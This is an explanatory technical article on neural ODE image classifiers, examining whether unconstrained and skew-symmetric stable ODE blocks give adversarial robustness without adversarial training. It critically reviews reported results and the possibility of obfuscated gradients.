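# Neural ODEs, skew-symmetric layers and adversarial robustness without adversarial training

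## What is a neural ODE, and what would it mean for one to resist adversarial perturbations?

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a block of a neural network that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The block's input is the starting state x(0), a trained network f gives the rate of change dx/dt = f(x, t), and the output is the state x(T) at a fixed later time T. The state changes continuously, rather than through a finite stack of layers as in an ordinary deep network, so the block can be analyzed with stability theory, which studies whether solutions that start close together stay close.

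Image classifiers have a similar problem. A change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice, called an adversarial perturbation, can make an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong label. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which researchers deliberately perturb the training images and train the network on the results. This takes a lot of computing time and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Several groups have hoped to get the same resistance while reducing these drawbacks, by constraining the weights of a neural ODE so that its motion is stable and then training it in the normal way.

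### From residual layers to a differential equation

Neural ODEs start from the residual network (ResNet), an image-recognition network in which each block adds a correction f(x) to its input x, so that x becomes x + f(x). Multiplying the correction by a small number h gives x + h·f(x), which is one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. The method assumes that the current rate of change, f(x), stays constant for a time h and updates x accordingly.

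Kidger (2022), in *On Neural Differential Equations*, derives the residual block from the ODE instead. Replacing dx/dt with the finite difference (x(t + h) − x(t))/h and rearranging gives x(t + h) = x(t) + h·f(x(t), t), which is a residual block once h is absorbed into f. A ResNet with ten blocks is therefore a ten-step Euler solution of some equation. Each block normally has its own weights, which corresponds to an f that changes with t.

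Networks described by differential equations are older than ResNets. Ruseckas (2019), in *Differential equations as models of deep neural networks*, traces them to the continuous-time recurrent networks of Cohen and Grossberg and of Hopfield, where stability theory was already used to prove that the activity settles to a limit. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, added the idea of taking the limit of more and more layers with smaller and smaller steps, and solving the resulting equation with a general-purpose numerical solver. The designer specifies f and the desired accuracy, and the solver determines where to evaluate f.

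In the simplest example, the state x is a single number and the "network" has a single weight w, so dx/dt = w·x. The state starts at x(0) = 1, and two Euler steps of h = 0.5 take it to T = 1. With w = 1, the first step gives 1 + 0.5·1 = 1.5 and the second gives 1.5 + 0.5·1.5 = 2.25. The exact answer is e, about 2.72, so two steps fall well short (three steps of one third would reach 2.37). The table adds a second starting point, 1.1, and a second weight, −1.

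| w | x(0) | After step 1 | After step 2 | Exact x(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.718 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 2.475 | 2.990 |
| −1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.368 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.405 |

With w = 1, the gap between the two inputs grows from 0.1 to 0.225. With w = −1, it shrinks to 0.025. Both models are neural ODEs, so whether small differences grow depends on f, not just on the model being continuous.

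### Solvers and tolerances

A fixed-step solver uses steps that the designer sets in advance, as in the table. Step size affects accuracy, and it can also determine whether the gap between two inputs grows or shrinks. If w = −1, a single Euler step of h = 3 takes each starting point x to x − 3x = −2x, which doubles the gap even though the true solutions draw together.

An adaptive-step solver estimates its own error. A common method computes each trial step twice, with a less accurate and a more accurate formula, and uses the difference as the error estimate. Take w = 1, x = 1 and h = 0.5 again. Euler's method gives 1.5. Heun's method, which averages the slope at the start (1) and the slope at Euler's predicted endpoint (1.5), gives 1 + 0.5·1.25 = 1.625. The results differ by 0.125. If the designer has set an error tolerance of 0.01, the solver rejects the step and tries a shorter one. The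 difference here is h²/2, so a step of about 0.14 would pass. Where the motion is gentle, the solver lengthens its steps again. Dormand–Prince (dopri5), the most common solver in this literature, uses this method with fourth- and fifth-order formulas.

Two different images can therefore pass through different numbers of steps in the same network. Chen and colleagues found that the number of evaluations of f also increased throughout training, presumably because the learned motion became more complicated. In their classification experiments, they could loosen the tolerance to 0.001 without losing accuracy. Kidger notes that steps and tolerances in this field are often very coarse by the standards of numerical analysis, and that a network trained with one coarse solver may fail with another. In practice, the solver is part of the classifier, so a theorem about the exact equation may not apply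 to the system an attacker targets.

### Two ways to get a gradient

Training requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, while most attacks require its derivative with respect to the input. There are two main ways to compute either derivative for a neural ODE.

One way to compute the gradient is to differentiate through each step of the solver, as with the layers of any other network. In the example with w = 1, each of the two Euler steps multiplies the state by 1.5, so the derivative of the output with respect to the input is 1.5² = 2.25.

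The other method, which Chen and colleagues popularized, does not differentiate through the solver's steps. Let a(t), the adjoint, be the derivative of the loss with respect to the state at time t. It obeys its own differential equation, da/dt = −a·∂f/∂x. The last layer of the network supplies a(T), and solving backwards from T to 0 gives the derivative at the block's input. One further integral gives the derivatives for the weights. Ruseckas derives the same equation by treating a(t) as a Lagrange multiplier that enforces dx/dt = f, and points out that the equation is linear in a even when the forward equation is not linear in x. In the example, ∂f/∂x = 1, so an accurate backward solve turns a(1) = 1 into a(0) = e ≈ 2.72.

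The first route gives 2.25, the derivative of the two-step network actually in use, and the second gives 2.72, the derivative of the exact equation that the network approximates. According to *Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2020), gradients from these two routes differ unless the solver handles both equations accurately, and adaptive solvers can return inaccurate gradients when the tolerance is loose and the forward and backward passes take different steps.

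The adjoint method saves memory because it doesn't store the intermediate states, but it can be slower. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) reports that, on a 100-node spring system with dopri5, the adjoint used 1,879 MiB of GPU memory and took 5.4 seconds per training epoch, compared with 15,954 MiB and 3.5 seconds for differentiating through the solver.

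The usual version of the adjoint method saves that memory by recomputing x(t) backwards from x(T), which can be inaccurate when the dynamics are stable. Solutions that converge exponentially in forward time diverge exponentially in backward time, so small numerical errors grow rapidly during the recomputation. Kidger shows this with the equation dx/dt = λx, where λ < 0. Storing a few intermediate states mostly fixes the problem. Chen and colleagues did not find it a problem in practice, while Kidger prefers to differentiate through the solver whenever there is enough memory.

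### The classifier around the ODE block

A neural ODE image classifier usually starts with convolutional layers that shrink the image and turn it into features. The ODE block then transforms the features, and a final linear layer turns x(T) into one score per class. The class with the highest score becomes the predicted label, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues built such a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by taking a ResNet with two downsampling stages and replacing its six residual blocks with an ODE block. Their network reached a test error of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% and 0.60 million for the ResNet.

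Kidger generally promotes neural ODEs but does not recommend them for image classification. Standard residual networks are easier to work with, and continuous time usually adds little benefit. A real gain in robustness would change that assessment, which is one reason to examine the robustness claims closely.

Even if the ODE block provably never increases the distance between two states, the layers before and after it can still amplify a perturbation. The convolutional layers before the block may turn a faint change in the pixels into a large change in the features. The final layer can undo the block's shrinking. In the table, the shrinking block (w = −1, two Euler steps) sends the inputs 1.0 and 1.1 to 0.25 and 0.275. If the final layer multiplies these by 9, the scores are 2.25 and 2.475, exactly those of the expanding block. If the classifier answers "dog" above 2.4 and "cat" below, both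 networks change their answer between the two inputs. The two networks compute the same function, and ordinary training does not penalise a final weight of 9.

### Budgets and attackers

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In this literature, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, and the size of δ in some norm may not exceed a budget ε.

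Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, this means the attacker may change every pixel by up to about 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size of δ is its Euclidean length, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

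The two budgets are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, and changing each by 0.031 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.7. A proof that covers every ℓ2 perturbation up to length 0.5 therefore does not cover most of the perturbations available to an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.031. Stability theorems tend to be stated in Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, while the best-known benchmarks use ℓ∞.

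A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. For a neural ODE, the attacker also knows the solver and its tolerance. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Researchers usually judge a defence against white-box attackers, because a defence that works only while its details stay secret is weak.

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the one-dimensional example with w = 1, x = 1, the label "cat" and ε = 0.1, this moves x to 1.1 and changes the answer to "dog". Real loss surfaces curve, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps (20 in PGD-20), recomputes the gradient at each one, and brings the input back inside the budget whenever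 a step leaves it.

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest perturbation that raises some wrong class's score above the correct class's score. It uses the raw scores rather than the softmax probabilities, so its gradient does not vanish when the classifier is very confident. Many papers use only its loss function, inside a PGD loop with a fixed ε.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) needs no gradients from the model. It shifts the input slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, compares the two losses, and averages over many such directions to estimate which change to the input would increase the loss. This takes many queries per image, but it works even when the network's computed gradients are wrong.

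AutoAttack is a fixed package of four attacks: two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Since the evaluator has almost nothing to tune, results from different papers are easier to compare. But a fixed package can miss a weakness that an attack tailored to the defence would find.

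### Training with and without an attacker

Huang and colleagues give the two kinds of training in one line each. Natural training chooses the network f to minimise the loss on the data as they are, min over f of L(f, x). Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within the budget:

min over f of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f, x′) ]

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so in practice people approximate it with a few steps of PGD. With ten steps, each weight update needs eleven gradient computations instead of one, and in a neural ODE each of those requires a full forward solve and a backward pass.

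Adversarial training also lowers natural accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images), typically by more than 10% according to Huang and colleagues. They describe the min-max problem as notoriously unstable and cite evidence that adversarial training does poorly when a network has to withstand ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks at the same time. These limitations make a naturally trained robust network attractive.

TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, minimises the natural loss plus a second term, multiplied by a constant β, that measures how far the predicted probabilities can move when the input moves within the budget. This second term penalises changes in the predictions without using the true label. A larger β raises robust accuracy (accuracy under a stated attack and budget) but lowers natural accuracy. A stable architecture is also meant to limit changes in the predictions, but through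 the form of its equations rather than through thousands of simulated attacks.

### Surviving attacks and proving robustness

When a paper reports 60% robust accuracy under PGD-20, it means that PGD-20 failed to fool the network on 60% of the test images. This measure of empirical robustness is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where PGD-20 failed. The risk of overestimating robustness is greatest when a defence has obfuscated gradients, which can keep the attack from finding adversarial inputs that exist within the perturbation budget.

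Certifying that a network is robust on an image requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since an image without a proof may still be safe. For the same network and budget, true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and for large networks the gap between these two can be wide.

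### From close states to an unchanged label

The hope behind stable neural ODEs is that if nearby inputs stay close all the way through the network, a small perturbation should not change the label. A Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a map can stretch the distance between two inputs, turns this into something that one can check. Let K₁ be the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor and K₂ that of the ODE block, both in Euclidean distance. A perturbation of length at most ε then moves x(T) by at most K₂·K₁·ε. Let m be the lead of the correct class's score over a rival's, and let v be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the final layer. The rival cannot overtake as long as

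m > ‖v‖ · K₂ · K₁ · ε

and if this holds for every rival, the label is certified.

*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) uses a more local version of the idea, tying adversarial vulnerability to high sensitivity of the output to the input. It measures this sensitivity with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which neighbouring solutions separate between time 0 and time T. For dx/dt = w·x, the exponent is w. This first-order measure describes very small perturbations around one particular input, and a budget of 0.031 on each of 3,072 values may not be small enough for it to apply.

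Stable architectures aim to limit K₂ by constraining the weights of the ODE block. For instance, they may make the weights skew-symmetric, so that the state tends to rotate instead of spreading out. The constraint holds regardless of how training adjusts the weights. These architectures leave K₁, ‖v‖ and m to natural training.

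## Are unconstrained neural ODEs more robust than ordinary networks?

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) reported in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* that an ODE block by itself, with no constraints on its weights, makes a classifier harder to attack. Later papers on stable neural ODEs often build on this result.

### The first comparison

Yan and colleagues built pairs of classifiers with the same convolutional feature extractor and the same final linear layer. Between these two parts, the ordinary convolutional network (CNN) has a residual block, while the neural ODE uses the same kind of layers for its f, with the time t as an extra input channel. The two networks have nearly the same number of parameters, about 140,000 for MNIST and for SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and about 280,000 for a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

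They solved the ODE with ten Euler steps of size 0.1 and differentiated through the solver, which avoids the mismatch between the exact equation and the network in use. They trained every model with three random seeds. Their robust accuracy covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it is somewhat higher than it would be over the whole test set.

| Training | Data | Attack and budget (ℓ∞) | CNN (%) | Neural ODE (%) |
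|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | MNIST | FGSM, 0.3 | 24.0 | 42.1 |
| Natural | SVHN | FGSM, 8/255 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| Natural | ImageNet subset | FGSM, 8/255 | 18.1 | 27.2 |
| With Gaussian noise | MNIST | PGD, 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| With Gaussian noise | SVHN | PGD, 5/255 | 14.0 | 27.2 |
| With Gaussian noise | ImageNet subset | PGD, 5/255 | 11.2 | 12.3 |

The neural ODE beats the ordinary network in every row, but the margin depends on the data and the attack. On the ImageNet subset under PGD, it leads by 1.1 points, which is about the variation between seeds. On SVHN at 5/255, the noise-trained neural ODE leads by 24 points under FGSM (49.4% against 25.3%) and by 13 points under the stronger PGD. The paper gives no step count for PGD, and the comparison includes no Carlini–Wagner or gradient-free attack. On CIFAR-10, the only adversarial attack was FGSM, and at 8/255 the neural ODE scored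 31.2% against the CNN's 24.3%. Huang and colleagues accept that the neural ODEs were more robust than CNNs, but note that the neural ODEs were much less robust than adversarially trained networks.

An experiment in the paper's appendix weakens the case for continuous time. The neural ODE evaluates its function f ten times per image, whereas the CNN runs its middle block once, so the neural ODE uses more computation even though the two models match in parameters. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the MNIST test with a neural ODE that takes 20 Euler steps and a residual network that applies a single block 20 times with the same weights. Under FGSM at 0.3, the neural ODE's lead fell from 18 points over the CNN to less than 4 over the residual network (53.4% against 49.7%). Under PGD at 0.2, the neural ODE scored 11.8% and the residual network 4.8%.

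The residual network in this control is nearly a neural ODE. It computes x + f(x) 20 times, while the neural ODE computes x + 0.05·f(x, t) 20 times. Most of the FGSM advantage on MNIST therefore seems to come from applying the same layers repeatedly, which an ordinary network can also do. The rest may come from the neural ODE's smaller steps.

### Solution curves that never cross

Yan and colleagues explain the advantage with a standard theorem. If f is continuous in t and Lipschitz in the state, two solutions that start at different points never meet. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional state. Let z₁(t) be the solution for a clean input, and let z₂(t) and z₃(t) be solutions that start just below and just above it. A slightly perturbed input starts between z₂(0) and z₃(0). Its solution can't cross either neighbour, so it must end between z₂(T) and z₃(T), and the perturbation can change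 the output by at most |z₃(T) − z₂(T)|. They argue that a CNN has no such bound and that neural ODEs are therefore "intrinsically robust".

But the neighbouring curves can move apart. For example, the equation dx/dt = 5x has the solution x(t) = x(0)·e^(5t), so every gap between curves grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, in one unit of time. Starting points of 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 end at about 146.9, 148.4 and 149.9. The middle curve stays between its neighbours throughout, but a perturbation of 0.01 grows to about 1.5.

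This picture also holds only when the state is a single number. In two or more dimensions, a curve that starts between two others can go around them without touching either. Only a closed shell of neighbouring curves would confine it, and the shell can stretch too.

The theorem also doesn't distinguish neural ODEs from residual networks. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L. If h·L is below 1, one Euler step, x + h·f(x), keeps different states different, because h·f(x) changes by less than the distance between them. A residual block is the same step with h = 1, so it has this property when L is below 1. When h·L is above 1, Euler solutions can cross, unlike exact solutions. For example, the step of h = 3 for dx/dt = −x, discussed earlier, sends 1.0 and 1.1 to −2.0 and −2.2, reversing their order.

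### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

The actual guarantee comes from Grönwall's inequality, which Yan and colleagues state in their appendix. The distance between two solutions can grow no faster than the difference between their velocities, and that difference is at most L times the current distance. A quantity whose growth rate is at most L times its own size can grow by at most e^(LT) by time T, so

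‖z₁(T) − z₂(T)‖ ≤ e^(LT) · ‖z₁(0) − z₂(0)‖

For dx/dt = 5x and T = 1, the bound is e⁵ ≈ 148, and the gap between two solutions grows by exactly that factor. The equation dx/dt = −5x has the same Lipschitz constant and therefore the same bound, but its gaps shrink by a factor of 148. The inequality limits how much a gap can grow, but it can't be used to distinguish an expanding equation from a contracting one.

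Ordinary residual networks have a bound of the same kind. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Chu, Wei and Zhao, 2020) derives it for Euler's method, where n steps of size h can stretch a gap by a factor of at most (1 + h·L)ⁿ. With L = 5 and ten steps of 0.1, this factor is about 58. Setting h = 1 gives (1 + L)ⁿ, the bound for a residual network of n blocks. Both this bound and e^(LT) can be enormous.

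Natural training places no direct limit on L, so the learned equation can widen the gaps between neighbouring curves where that helps separate the classes. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* tries to prevent this by suppressing rapid separation of the curves during training.

### TisODE: penalising movement after time T

Yan and colleagues also considered L too difficult to bound directly, so they proposed the time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE). They remove t from the dynamics, giving dz/dt = f(z), and add a training penalty for movement after the output time T.

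The reasoning uses the fact that a time-invariant equation moves a state in the same way whenever the state arrives. Suppose a perturbed input happens to start at z₁(T′), a point that the clean solution reaches slightly later. The perturbed solution then follows the clean one with a head start of T′ and ends at z₁(T + T′). Its output differs from z₁(T) only by the distance the clean solution covers between T and T + T′. If the clean solution has almost stopped by time T, this distance is small. The penalty therefore adds up, for each training image, the movement between T and 2T:

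L_ss = Σᵢ ‖ ∫ from T to 2T of |f(zᵢ(t))| dt ‖

Yan and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.1 in the loss.

The argument covers only perturbations that lie on the clean input's path, but an attacker can push the state in any direction the feature extractor allows. With dx/dt = 5x, an image whose features are at x = 0 never moves, so its penalty is zero, even though a neighbour that starts at 0.01 ends near 1.5. Other training images would incur a penalty under this equation, which discourages such expansion where data are plentiful but doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

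TisODE's measured gains over the plain neural ODE are modest. With Gaussian noise in training, it improved accuracy by two to seven percentage points under FGSM. Under PGD at the largest budgets, accuracy rose from 13.0% to 13.2% on MNIST, from 27.2% to 28.2% on SVHN and from 12.3% to 14.5% on the ImageNet subset. Randomly resizing and padding the input raised the SVHN figure to 71.0%, but a CNN with the same randomisation reached 64.5%. Randomisation also makes each gradient noisy, so such figures mean little unless the attack averages over many random draws.

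Yan and colleagues trained a CNN, a neural ODE and TisODE adversarially on MNIST with FGSM examples at ε = 0.3. All three then scored between 98% and 99% under FGSM at that budget. PGD at the same budget reduced the CNN to 5.3% and the neural ODE to 12.3%, while TisODE kept 78.9%. A high FGSM score can therefore be weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

TisODE also scored 66.5% in this test under FGSM at ε = 0.5, but that cannot be its true robust accuracy. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with this budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, so its accuracy can be at most about 11%, the share of the most common digit in the test set. Any higher score means that the attack missed adversarial inputs. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022) repeats the claims for neural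 ODEs and TisODE. It reports AutoAttack results for a separate defence but none for neural ODEs.

### A stronger claim with an adaptive-step solver

Chu and colleagues went further and claimed that naturally trained neural ODEs are more robust than adversarially trained networks. They used dopri5, an adaptive-step solver, and long integration times (T = 100 for MNIST and T = 500 for CIFAR-10). On CIFAR-10, their network had 69.94% natural accuracy and 59.06% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, while a residual network trained with TRADES had 86.14% and 44.50%, respectively. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell to 0% under a 40-step PGD attack with the same perturbation limit.

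They attribute the difference to step size, arguing that a ResNet's step of h = 1 invalidates the stability bound, while an adaptive solver preserves a weaker version of it. However, their bound grows exponentially with L·T. At T = 500, even a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the theory can't explain the accuracy they measured.

The results themselves give reasons for doubt:

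- Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed between 60.65% and 60.70% while the budget grew from 8/255 to 20/255. A larger budget should give the attacker better options, so a flat line suggests that the gradient pointed nowhere useful.
- On MNIST at ε = 0.5, the network scored 97.48% under FGSM and 75.23% under PGD, against the ceiling of about 11% described above.
- The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, starts from a badly distorted image that already fools the classifier and then reduces the distortion. With 1,000 queries per image it had almost no effect on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 Chu and colleagues concede that the neural ODE "also fails".

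Together, these patterns suggest obfuscated gradients. Huang and colleagues had reported a few months earlier that adaptive-step solvers can give PGD misleading gradients. Their explanation doesn't directly apply to Yan and colleagues' results, because Yan and colleagues used a fixed-step solver.

### Solver tolerance changes the result

*Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization*, by Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues, reports that neural ODEs become less robust when the solver is more accurate. This suggests that the robustness doesn't come from the continuous dynamics, because if it did, a more accurate solver should preserve it. Their earlier work had found that neural ODEs withstand PGD better than ResNets do, and that a looser tolerance helps. The follow-up used the ℓ2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest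 successful perturbation.

Their neural ODE has one convolutional layer, a dopri5 block and a linear classifier. They trained it with a tolerance of 0.001 and attacked the first 5,000 test images, leaving out those the model already misclassified. In the main experiment, the attacker and the classifier used the same tolerance.

| Model and tolerance | MNIST error (%) | MNIST attack success (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-10 attack success (%) | CIFAR-10 mean perturbation (×10⁻⁵) |
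|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.4 | 99.7 | 7.3 | 100 | 2.6 |
| Neural ODE, 0.0001 | 0.5 | 99.7 | 9.1 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Neural ODE, 0.001 | 0.5 | 90.7 | 9.2 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Neural ODE, 0.01 | 0.6 | 74.4 | 9.3 | 100 | 4.1 |
| Neural ODE, 0.1 | 0.8 | 71.6 | 10.6 | 100 | 8.0 |
| Neural ODE, 1 | 1.2 | 69.7 | 11.3 | 100 | 13.7 |

At the tightest tolerance, where the network follows the exact equation most closely, the neural ODE is no more robust than the ResNet. The attack succeeds equally often on MNIST and needs a slightly smaller perturbation on CIFAR-10. The neural ODE gains an advantage as the solver becomes less accurate. On CIFAR-10 the attack still always succeeds, but the average perturbation grows about sixfold between the tightest and loosest settings. The attack was limited to 100 optimisation steps, so the lower success rates on MNIST may be partly due to the attack missing adversarial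 inputs that exist.

Carrara and colleagues then kept the attacker's tolerance at the training value of 0.001 and varied the classifier's, sampling 20 values per image between 0.00001 and 0.1. The adversarial images fooled the classifier most often when the two tolerances matched. On CIFAR-10, at the loosest tolerances, the classifier labelled about 60% of the adversarial images correctly, and its accuracy on clean images stayed near 90%. This is probably because the attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a small change in numerical error can push the state back across.

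They turned this into a detector that classifies each image 20 times with random tolerances and rejects it if too few answers agree. On CIFAR-10, one setting accepted 92.5% of clean images and let through 15% of adversarial ones. But the attacker in this test knew the network but not the detector. An attack tailored to the defence could search for a perturbation that works across many tolerances. Carrara and colleagues expect that search to take a lot of computation and left testing such an attack to future work.

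Robustness also depends on the solver's formula, even among solvers with the same order of accuracy. Gusak, Daulbaev and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, point out that Yan and colleagues ignored this dependence. Gusak and colleagues varied one parameter in a family of second-order methods that includes Heun's method, and found that this changed robust accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their MNIST attack was weak, though, because seven steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 0.055 from its value at the start of the attack, far short of the budget of 0.3.

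Gusak and colleagues also drew a slightly different solver at each training epoch. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 31.8% to 32.8%, a gain no larger than the standard error. Their baseline, a neural ODE with eight fixed steps and standard training, had only 31.8% accuracy at a budget of 2/255, whereas Chu and colleagues reported 59% with dopri5 at four times that budget. The architectures differ, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that neural ODEs are robust in general.

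### A near tie on larger networks

Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) made a more recent comparison in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, although their main aim was to test a stabilised model. They trained a ResNet-18 and an unconstrained neural ODE with a ResNet-18 feature extractor, then averaged accuracy over five white-box attacks at 8/255 and 16/255.

| Data | ResNet-18 (%) | Neural ODE (%) |
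|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 65.61 | 66.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.26 | 40.76 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 18.37 | 17.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 10.38 | 10.41 |

The neural ODE gains about half a point on two datasets, loses about half a point on CIFAR-100 and ties on the fourth. Luo and colleagues nevertheless introduce neural ODEs as intrinsically robust. In this design a large ordinary network does most of the processing before the ODE block, so the block has less influence than in the small models of Yan and colleagues. That makes the similar results less surprising, but it also suggests that adding an unconstrained ODE block to a modern classifier gives little protection.

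The absolute scores are probably too high for both models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ResNet-18 scored 39.66% under single-step FGSM and 52.48% under ten-step PGD, although PGD should be the stronger attack. Doubling the budget lowered the PGD score by only half a point. Luo and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at 16/255 on three stabilised neural ODEs, whose scores fell to between 3% and 7%, but they did not run it on the unconstrained one.

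## How does a skew-symmetric layer make the dynamics stable?

Natural training doesn't control whether the gap between two solutions of a neural ODE grows or shrinks. One way to rule out growth is to give the ODE block a skew-symmetric weight matrix, which equals the negative of its transpose. In a linear equation, such a matrix keeps the distance between any two solutions constant.

### Why the distance stays constant

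Take dx/dt = Ax and let u be the difference between two solutions. Because the equation is linear, u obeys the same equation, du/dt = Au. The squared length of u is uᵀu, and the product rule gives its rate of change:

d/dt ‖u‖² = (Au)ᵀu + uᵀ(Au) = uᵀ(Aᵀ + A)u

For a skew-symmetric matrix, Aᵀ + A is zero, so the distance never changes. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part, and by the formula, only the symmetric part can change the distance.

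The smallest example has two coordinates, with dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁. The velocity is always at right angles to the state, so the state moves around a circle. In one unit of time, the point (1, 0) turns through one radian to (0.540, 0.841), and the point (1.1, 0) turns to (0.594, 0.926). The two points stay 0.1 apart. The Lipschitz constant of this equation is 1, so Grönwall's inequality guarantees only that the gap grows by at most a factor of e in that time.

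With more coordinates, the motion is still a rotation. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) explain in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* that the solution of any linear equation dx/dt = Ax is x(t) = exp(At)·x(0), where exp(At) is the matrix exponential I + At + (At)²/2 + … . If A is skew-symmetric, the transpose of exp(At) is its inverse, exp(−At), so exp(At) is orthogonal and preserves all lengths and angles. The space splits into separate planes, each rotating at its own speed ω, and the eigenvalues of A are the imaginary numbers ±iω. If the number of coordinates is odd, at least one direction stays still.

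The result holds only for Euclidean (ℓ2) distance. A rotation by 45 degrees can turn the difference (0.1, 0.1) into (0, 0.141), which raises the largest coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm) by a factor of √2. With 3,072 coordinates, the factor can reach √3072, or about 55. A block that preserves ℓ2 distance may therefore still increase a perturbation's ℓ∞ norm.

### Three small networks

The skew-symmetric design comes from research on training very deep networks. The derivative of a deep network's output with respect to an early layer is a product with one factor per layer. With a hundred factors of 1.1, the product is about 14,000 and the gradient explodes, while with a hundred factors of 0.9, it is about 0.00003, so the gradient vanishes and the early layers hardly learn. In an example from Ehrhardt and colleagues, a vanishing gradient left an ordinary network of only 12 layers with 51% test accuracy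 at telling red points from blue ones.

In *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (2019, first released in 2017), Haber and Ruthotto traced both problems to the stability of the underlying differential equation. They mention adversarial attacks only in passing, as an example of a problem that arises when a network is very sensitive to its input. Their experiments measure ordinary accuracy.

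They illustrate the problem with three residual networks that have two features per input. Each network has ten identical layers, a step size of h = 0.1 and tanh activation. The networks differ only in their weight matrix. Two of the inputs, (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), start 0.28 apart, and the last column of the table gives the distance between them after the ten layers.

| Matrix | Rows | Eigenvalues | Final distance |
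|---|---|---|---|
| K₊ | (2, −2), (0, 2) | 2, 2 | 1.21 |
| K₋ | (−2, 0), (2, −2) | −2, −2 | 0.08 |
| K₀ | (0, −1), (1, 0) | i, −i | 0.30 |

With K₊, the two inputs move in opposite directions. Haber and Ruthotto argue that such a network will generalise poorly because it amplifies small deviations in the data. With K₋, all inputs collapse towards the origin. With the skew-symmetric matrix K₀, the inputs rotate and stay about as far apart as they were. The small increase in distance, from 0.28 to 0.30, is a solver error.

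A collapse shrinks any perturbation, but it also shrinks the differences that the classifier needs. Under K₋, gaps eventually decay roughly like e^(−2t), which is a factor of about 0.00005 at t = 5. Haber and Ruthotto compare recovering the input from such a network to running the heat equation backwards. Once heat has spread evenly through a metal bar, you can no longer tell from the temperature where the hot spot was. Training also becomes harder because changes to the early weights barely affect the output.

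Uniform shrinking doesn't make the network more robust. As the earlier one-dimensional example showed, it shrinks the perturbation and the distance between the classes by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and the final layer can undo the shrinking. A rotation also leaves the ratio unchanged, so it neither helps nor hinders an attacker. Any improvement has to come from dynamics that treat some directions differently from others.

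### Building the constraint into the weights

Haber and Ruthotto don't ask the training algorithm to find a skew-symmetric matrix. They train an unrestricted square matrix K and use this combination in the layer:

½(K − Kᵀ − γI)

Here I is the identity matrix and γ is a small constant, zero or positive. The difference K − Kᵀ is skew-symmetric for any K, so gradient descent can change K freely without breaking the constraint. The constraint makes the layer less flexible, because an n × n matrix has n² independent entries in general, but K − Kᵀ has only n(n − 1)/2. For n = 2, the only independent entry is the speed of rotation.

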